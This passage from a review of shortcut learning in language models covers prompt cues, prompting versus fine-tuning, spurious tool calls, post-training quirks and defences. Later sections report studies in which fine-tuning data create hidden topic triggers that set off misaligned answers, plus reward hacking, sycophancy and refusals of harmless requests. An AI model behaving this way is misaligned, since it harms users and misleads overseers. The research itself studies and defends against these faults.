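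A plain instruction to use the top or bottom object worked almost perfectly, and the models followed instructions to use the written word or the pictured object in over 96% of answers. Instructions worked poorly for choosing between foreground and background and between fine and coarse detail. Gavrikov and colleagues trained probes on the information that the image encoder passes to the language model and found that several of the cues that were hard to select with instructions were also hard to recover from this information. When they instead trained a few extra inputs to the image encoder, the models followed the chosen cue 87% to 99% of the time in the two cases where instructions had worked poorly, compared with at most 68% for instructions on the same models. A prompt can only help a model select a feature if enough information about that feature reaches the language model.

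A prompt's examples can also conflict with each other. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted the rule in some of the examples and decoded the models' predictions at each layer. By the final layers, the models had become confident in both the correct rule and the corrupted one, and their predictions did not always follow the correct one.

Another approach is to train models to ignore misleading cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each of four methods that teach a model to answer the same with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models follow this hint less often, but had a weaker effect on five other kinds of cue, including misleading examples in the prompt. Correct hints lost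 about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give the hint less weight without learning to judge whether it was right.

### The same data in a prompt and in fine-tuning

A user with a small dataset can put it in the prompt or fine-tune a model on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash and made-up facts that could not have appeared in its pretraining data.

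One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model was given a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning on text that put these celebrities' names before their descriptions, its accuracy was near zero, worse than random guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description. It had learned which names tend to come last, a rule that fits the training text but does not identify the person described.

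The advantage of prompting was smaller on other tests. With nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting was moderately better than fine-tuning at recognizing that glon are less dangerous than femp, and much better at combining two statements into a conclusion. On a larger set of related facts about invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same answers. When the data gave only the parent category of something, neither method was good at inferring its other properties.

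Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by using the model's ability to learn from a prompt. They put the training data in a prompt, asked a model to write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did as well as prompting or better on many of the tests. This method may help only in some cases, since *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that the added inferences did not help at all with new knowledge structures. Training a model to reason before answering helped with strict reversals, but putting the data in the prompt still worked best.

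Fine-tuning can work better than prompting on some tasks. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models on artificial languages in which a grammar generates strings of symbols. The models received up to 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The researchers then tested whether the models assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error. Fine-tuning worked better for most models. When the researchers changed rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change. Larger models tended to learn more from prompts, though not in every model family, while size made little difference to fine-tuning.

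These results may be compatible, because Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could use a stated fact in a new way, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it could recognize a pattern from many examples. The second study also found that the two methods often made similar strings easy or difficult for a model at first, but this similarity decreased as the model received more examples. Two methods can therefore fit the same training data well and still generalize differently.

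Unlike the two studies above, Schoch and Ji's planted a spurious feature, input length. Their models learned to rely on it from both prompts and fine-tuning. The comparison does not show which method is more prone to shortcuts, because the prompts contained 16 examples and the fine-tuning data 200. However, prompting had a practical advantage. When a fine-tuned model had learned to associate one class with short inputs, a prompt with long examples of that class counteracted the bias without further training.

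### Choosing context for fine-tuning

The two methods can also be combined. In *in-context fine-tuning*, each training example comes with other labeled examples in the prompt, so the model should learn the task while keeping its ability to use new examples later. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the result depends on how similar these examples are to the input. They fine-tuned four models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on translation and tested other tasks, such as turning questions into database queries.

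Models trained with randomly chosen context gained little from a closely related example at test time. With such an example in the prompt, they did worse than models fine-tuned without context. The context had rarely been useful during training, so the models relied almost entirely on in-weights learning.

Training on only the most similar examples caused the opposite problem. The models benefited from related examples but were usually less accurate without them, and they were more likely to copy from the prompt. Suppose a model has to translate "The committee rejected the budget", and its prompt contains a translation of "The committee approved the budget". The model can copy most of that translation, but it would reverse the meaning if it copied everything. To measure copying, the researchers shuffled the translations in the prompt so that none matched its source sentence. Models trained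 on similar examples were more likely to repeat a translation regardless of which sentence it was paired with.

The solution was to mix different kinds of context. For a chosen fraction p, the training data contained:

- random examples in a share 1 − p of the prompts;
- the most similar examples in a share p/2;
- one example chosen for its similarity, among random ones, in the remaining p/2.

If p is 0.4, these shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The random contexts force the model to learn the task in its weights, and the similar ones reward it for using the prompt. In the mixed contexts, indiscriminate copying usually fails, so the model has to identify the relevant example. In some of the random and similar contexts, the researchers also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the input and its correct output, in case the dataset had no close match.

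Models trained on this mixture did well with both related and unrelated examples and kept both forms of learning without copying more. The results changed little for p between 0.1 and 0.5. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell when the prompt contained a very similar example. But the method had an advantage in one test condition, which used a paraphrase with its correct output, because only this method had trained on such prompts. Malu and colleagues did not test classification or prompts with more than five examples, so it is unclear whether the mixture would also help a model resist a planted word.

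### Explanations in the prompt

An explanation can indicate to the model which feature of an example matters. Si and colleagues found that explanations naming the intended feature were the most effective change for text-davinci-002, but someone had to know that feature and write a template for it.

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested explanations that don't require anyone to name the shortcut. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for eight examples in each prompt, covering either only the correct label or the reasons for every possible label. In the second version, the tested model also had to give reasons for every possible label of the new input before choosing the best-supported answer.

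The table lists accuracy with no explanations, with explanations of the correct label, and with explanations of every label, in that order. HANS and PAWS contain pairs of sentences designed so that shared words are a misleading cue. SNLI is an ordinary dataset from the same source as the examples used for HANS.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88%, 86%, 89% | 65%, 64%, 71% | 91%, 90%, 90% |
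| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87%, 88%, 88% | 65%, 65%, 70% | 90%, 86%, 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73%, 78%, 85% | 58%, 56%, 66% | 87%, 85%, 84% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81%, 84%, 84% | 69%, 68%, 76% | 85%, 90%, 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 75%, 78%, 82% | 49%, 47%, 42% | 60%, 63%, 66% |

Explaining only the correct label helped most models on HANS but none on PAWS. Explaining every label improved all five models on HANS and four on PAWS, although the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on HANS were small. It lowered SNLI accuracy for four of the five models.

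Some of the benefit of explaining the correct label comes from reasoning in general. On ANLI, a difficult set of sentence pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 64.4% without explanations and 68.2% with explanations of the correct label. Asking it to think step by step gave 68.8%, and explanations of every label gave 70.9%. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so explanations of the correct label might add little for them.

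Higher accuracy on HANS and PAWS is consistent with less reliance on shared words, but better reasoning could also raise accuracy in other ways. Honda and Oka did not plant a cue and measure how often the models followed it. Adding explanations to prompts like the one with "water" would test this more directly.

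## Shortcuts learned when language models are fine-tuned

A shortcut that a language model learns in fine-tuning stays in its weights, unlike one it picks up from a prompt, which is gone when the prompt ends. Such a shortcut may not change the model's final answers. When a model works as an agent, its intermediate decisions, such as whether to search the web, can come to depend on a spurious feature of the prompt. So can a chatbot's habits, such as refusing, contradicting the user or writing code. An agent that searches the web for no good reason may ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a test that scores only final answers can miss the problem.

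### Needless web searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied this in a model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from code. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind and none to the other. For example, they put the label "WEB_INDEX_742" before each factual question as if it were the question's source. Two other cues for factual questions were the tag "REFERENCE" and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of which tools the model used.

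To measure the shortcut, the researchers gave the trained model each test question twice, as a counterfactual pair with and without the cue, and calculated

change in tool-call rate = rate of calls with the cue − rate of calls without it.

The test questions were mathematics problems, which a web search does not help solve. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model had not trained on. The table gives the search rate with the cue, then without it.

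| Cue on factual questions in training | DeepMath | Change | GSM8K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "WEB_INDEX_742" | 22.6%, 2.7% | +19.9 points | 40.1%, 0.9% | +39.2 points |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5%, 1.8% | +7.7 points | 21.3%, 1.2% | +20.1 points |
| Answer tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | +21.7 points | 9.5%, 0.0% | +9.5 points |

In models trained without a cue, the same cues raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

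Checking only the answers would barely have revealed the largest effect. On GSM8K, "WEB_INDEX_742" raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer tags caused far fewer searches there, yet accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, so the tags probably changed more than the choice of tool.

An imperfect correlation between cue and tool was enough to produce the shortcut. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answer tags also added to some mathematics questions. When 80% of the tagged questions were factual, the tags still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Exceptions had to make up more than a fifth of the tagged questions to remove the effect, whereas exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to weaken the proxy goal in CoinRun. A likely reason is that an agent that runs past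 the coin loses its reward, while a needless search usually doesn't reduce the reward. The exact threshold is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run.

### Whether only well-learned tools are affected

Cues that suggested code had much less effect. Yang and colleagues attached three such cues to the mathematics questions: the header of a Python notebook, the first line of a Python script and the tag "CODE". They then tested whether these cues led the model to run Python on factual questions. In a further test, they swapped the cues, putting the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematics questions. Each row below covers three cues and two sets of test questions.

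| Cue suggests | Attached in training to | Needless calls in the test | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Factual questions | Searches on mathematics | +7.7 to +39.2 points |
| Code | Mathematics questions | Python on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 points |
| Code | Factual questions | Searches on mathematics | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
| Searching | Mathematics questions | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 points |

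Even the 5.2 points in the second row are weak evidence of an effect of training, because the cue responsible, the first line of a Python script, also raised the rate by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to how well the model learned each task. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that, in the conditions they tested, shortcuts formed only for the tool the model had learned to use reliably. They also warn that agents may become more susceptible to shortcuts as they improve.

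The experiment is too small to establish this. It has two tools, and the model made progress with only one, so any other difference between searching and coding could explain the result. The swapped cues add little evidence. Code cues had almost no effect on factual questions, which shows that the cue must suggest the tool, even if the model has learned that tool well. But search cues do not suggest Python, so they would probably have had little effect on mathematics questions even if the model had mastered Python. The evidence that competence matters therefore comes from the first two rows, which differ in tool, questions and cues. Every run also used the same model, one random seed and only 30 training steps.

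A flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that the model used Python badly, either, since a model that already used it well would have the same curve. Whether a cue comes to trigger a tool may depend on whether calling the tool earns extra reward during training. A search can turn a wrong factual answer into a right one, so training strengthens searching in response to whatever the prompt contains, including the cue. If running code rarely changed whether an answer was right, training would have done little to strengthen it. One could test this by training on mathematics problems that the model can solve only with code, and checking whether the code cues start to trigger code use as its accuracy rises. Testing the warning about more capable agents would require comparing several models.

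### A penalty for needless calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues added a *tool-necessity reward*, which scores the decision to call a tool as well as the final answer:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, based on the question, the tool and the agent's input. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. Calls for double-checking or simple arithmetic count as unnecessary. Two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer.

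With this penalty, none of the three search cues raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on cued mathematics questions was higher than without the penalty in every case. But Yang and colleagues report these results only for mathematics, where searching is never useful, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well. Accuracy on factual questions would show whether this had happened. They also did not try a fixed penalty for every call, which would need no judge. The judge supplies information missing from the original reward about which tool each question requires. GroupDRO similarly relies on someone to supply group labels.

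### Habits from ordinary training data

Cues like the ones Yang and colleagues planted also occur by accident. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with *post-training*, which combines many datasets that each teach a particular behavior. As with robot videos from different laboratories, an irrelevant detail can identify which dataset an example came from, and therefore which behavior is expected. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of Tülu3, an open model with public training data, to such details.

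In one shortcut, Tülu3 learned to associate LaTeX, a typesetting notation, with a Python library for algebra. In a mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of its fine-tuning data, 23% of the questions have formulas in LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of the answers use the library. Tülu3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to questions without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more and its accuracy fell. This behavior persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

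Formatting can also change how much a model reasons. Tülu3's training data include many exercises in extracting information from a text, which use section labels such as "Context:" and have very short answers. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

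The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data. About 250 examples taught Tülu3 to reject questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also rejected true premises in the same format, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples or with added questions about real inventions. Both changes made the models reject fewer true premises while still rejecting over 90% of false ones.

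Commercial models from late 2025 have similar quirks. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. An automated search found other misplaced behavior in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, including needless code and refusals of harmless requests. The search is designed to find prompts that cause failures, so its results do not indicate how often users would encounter such failures. Outsiders cannot trace these failures to their causes without the training data.

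### Misbehavior that depends on the topic

A cue can also trigger harmful behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data can hide this problem without removing it. Their models gave sound answers to the standard test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful part of the training data.

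In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The training data included fish only in recipes and contained nothing about the maritime industry or fishing trips.

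The effect was stronger with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and the rest was ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt told the model to fill in a template that looked like Python code. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 of these conversations, the rate with the template was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

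Another defense, *inoculation prompting*, creates a shortcut on purpose. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behavior appropriate, so that the model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction and drops it when the instruction is absent. But similar wording can also trigger the behavior, even in an instruction that forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without an instruction, but they often did when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters, so the shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning. The results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better.

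Filtering harmful answers out of the data does not rule out such problems. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples in which selection by sex is appropriate, such as animal breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while scores on general safety tests barely changed. Unlike the poisonous recipes, every training answer was acceptable in its own context, but the models carried the behavior over to a context where it was not.

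### Why generic safety data leave the correlation intact

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) analyzes conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. It divides a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request the user makes. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,400 examples of bad security advice and adds 1,080 generic safety examples, which pair ordinary questions with good answers. All the prompts about security, and no others, then have bad answers. The intended distinction is between requests for security advice and other requests, but any mention of security predicts bad answers just as well and is probably easier to learn.

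Adding more generic examples cannot change this. Even with a million of them, all of the security prompts and none of the others would have bad answers. No example would penalize a model for misbehaving whenever security came up, just as no training image penalized the use of colored borders that always matched the class. Bakman and colleagues found results consistent with this reasoning in a similar test involving privacy. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce misalignment, while good answers from the affected domain did.

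A company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know which domain is affected, or whether the data are harmful at all. Mai and Kaczér designed ContextLift for this situation:

1. A simple text rule takes the opening sentences of a fine-tuning prompt, up to the first request, and keeps them if they have 6 to 60 words.
2. The method attaches these sentences to copies of generic safety examples and leaves the good answers as they are.
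3. The copies replace half of the safety examples, so the total amount of training data stays the same.

In one of the resulting prompts, the user mentions a worry about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*. This example pairs a security context with a good answer, and plays much the same role as the third object in the robot experiment, which was filmed from both camera views.

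A rough calculation suggests why so few copies can be enough. Between 7% and 15% of the fine-tuning prompts contain a usable opening, or about 380 to 810 examples, all with bad answers. The method adds 540 copies with good answers. This lowers the share of bad answers among prompts with such an opening from 100% to between 40% and 60%, so the opening is no longer a good predictor of which kind of answer to give.

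### How well ContextLift works

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad security, legal and medical advice, then asked it general questions preceded by a sentence about the user's situation. For example, the user might mention changing administrator passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, pooled over three training runs.

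| Added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic safety examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| The same, with half of them duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with openings from everyday conversations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with openings from the bad-advice prompts (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the sentence about the user's situation, generic safety examples lowered the rate to 1.9–5.6%, and ContextLift did about equally well. When bad advice made up only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, ContextLift lowered the rates from 7.5–18.3% to 2.0–4.1%. On four harmless fine-tuning tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

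The fourth row does not fit the theory well. Openings from everyday conversations do not pair security, law or medicine with good answers, yet they removed most of the misalignment. The domain still matters, because everyday remarks before the test questions triggered much less misalignment than remarks about the domain. But the copies may also have taught the model more generally to answer the request and not the remark before it. The failures that remained under ContextLift support this, because in 74% to 90% of them, depending on the domain, the model responded to the remark and gave bad advice about a topic that the user had mentioned only in passing.

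Bad medical advice after a medical remark is close to what the model was trained to give, so the test may not measure broad misalignment at all. But most of the effect remained when Mai and Kaczér excluded prompts that someone could read as requests for advice in the domain. On the remaining prompts, misalignment was still between 17.0% and 52.4% with generic safety examples, compared with 2.5% to 10.6% with ContextLift.

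ContextLift does not make the model safe within its fine-tuning domain, where 92.9% to 98.6% of its answers to requests for security, legal or medical advice were still misaligned. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success, because a defense that does not separate harmful data from harmless data should not stop a model from learning its task. The method covers only cues that appear in the openings of the fine-tuning prompts, which excludes a trigger such as the Python template unless it appears there. Mai and Kaczér tested one model and took the test remarks from the same domains as the lifted sentences. They could not properly test insecure code because it barely misaligned this model.

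### Further training on a model's own answers

Developers often continue to train a model on its own outputs. *Consistency training* rewards a model for responding similarly to related prompts or across repeated attempts, without human-written answers. This is risky because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models with known faults, one of which was a shortcut.

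In one experiment, researchers created a shortcut by selecting restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,019 of these reviews to predict the rating, and tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. On average, the models followed the ambiance rule in 40.3% of the test reviews.

Consistency training had no systematic effect on this figure, which fell in 86 of 173 runs. Five of the methods train the model on labels it gives to new examples, in some cases after choosing among several answers or revising a draft. None of the five changed the average by as much as 4 points in models of up to 20 billion parameters. The other two train a model to process an altered prompt as it does the original. The one that compares internal activity raised reliance on the shortcut by 9.5 points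 on average, and the one that compares outputs lowered it by 13.2, but neither result was statistically significant. Individual runs often moved up or down by 10 points or more, so a developer could not assume that reliance on the shortcut would stay the same.

The same methods had clearer effects on other faults. They reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63%. But they reduced *sycophancy*, here confirming a user's wrong answer, in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behavior that varies between attempts and reinforces behavior that is stable.

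The restaurant review results may have a simpler explanation. The further training seems to have used the other half of the selected reviews, in which ambiance and sentiment were still correlated. Labeling these reviews by ambiance gives nearly the same labels as labeling them by sentiment, so training on those labels favors neither rule.

The 70-billion-parameter models appeared to be an exception. They relied less on the shortcut in 9 of 10 runs, with an average reduction of 25.5 points. However, the ten runs applied five methods to only two fine-tuned models, so they are not independent tests. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained against hints by comparing prompts with and without the hint, but none of these five methods makes such a comparison for the word "ambiance".
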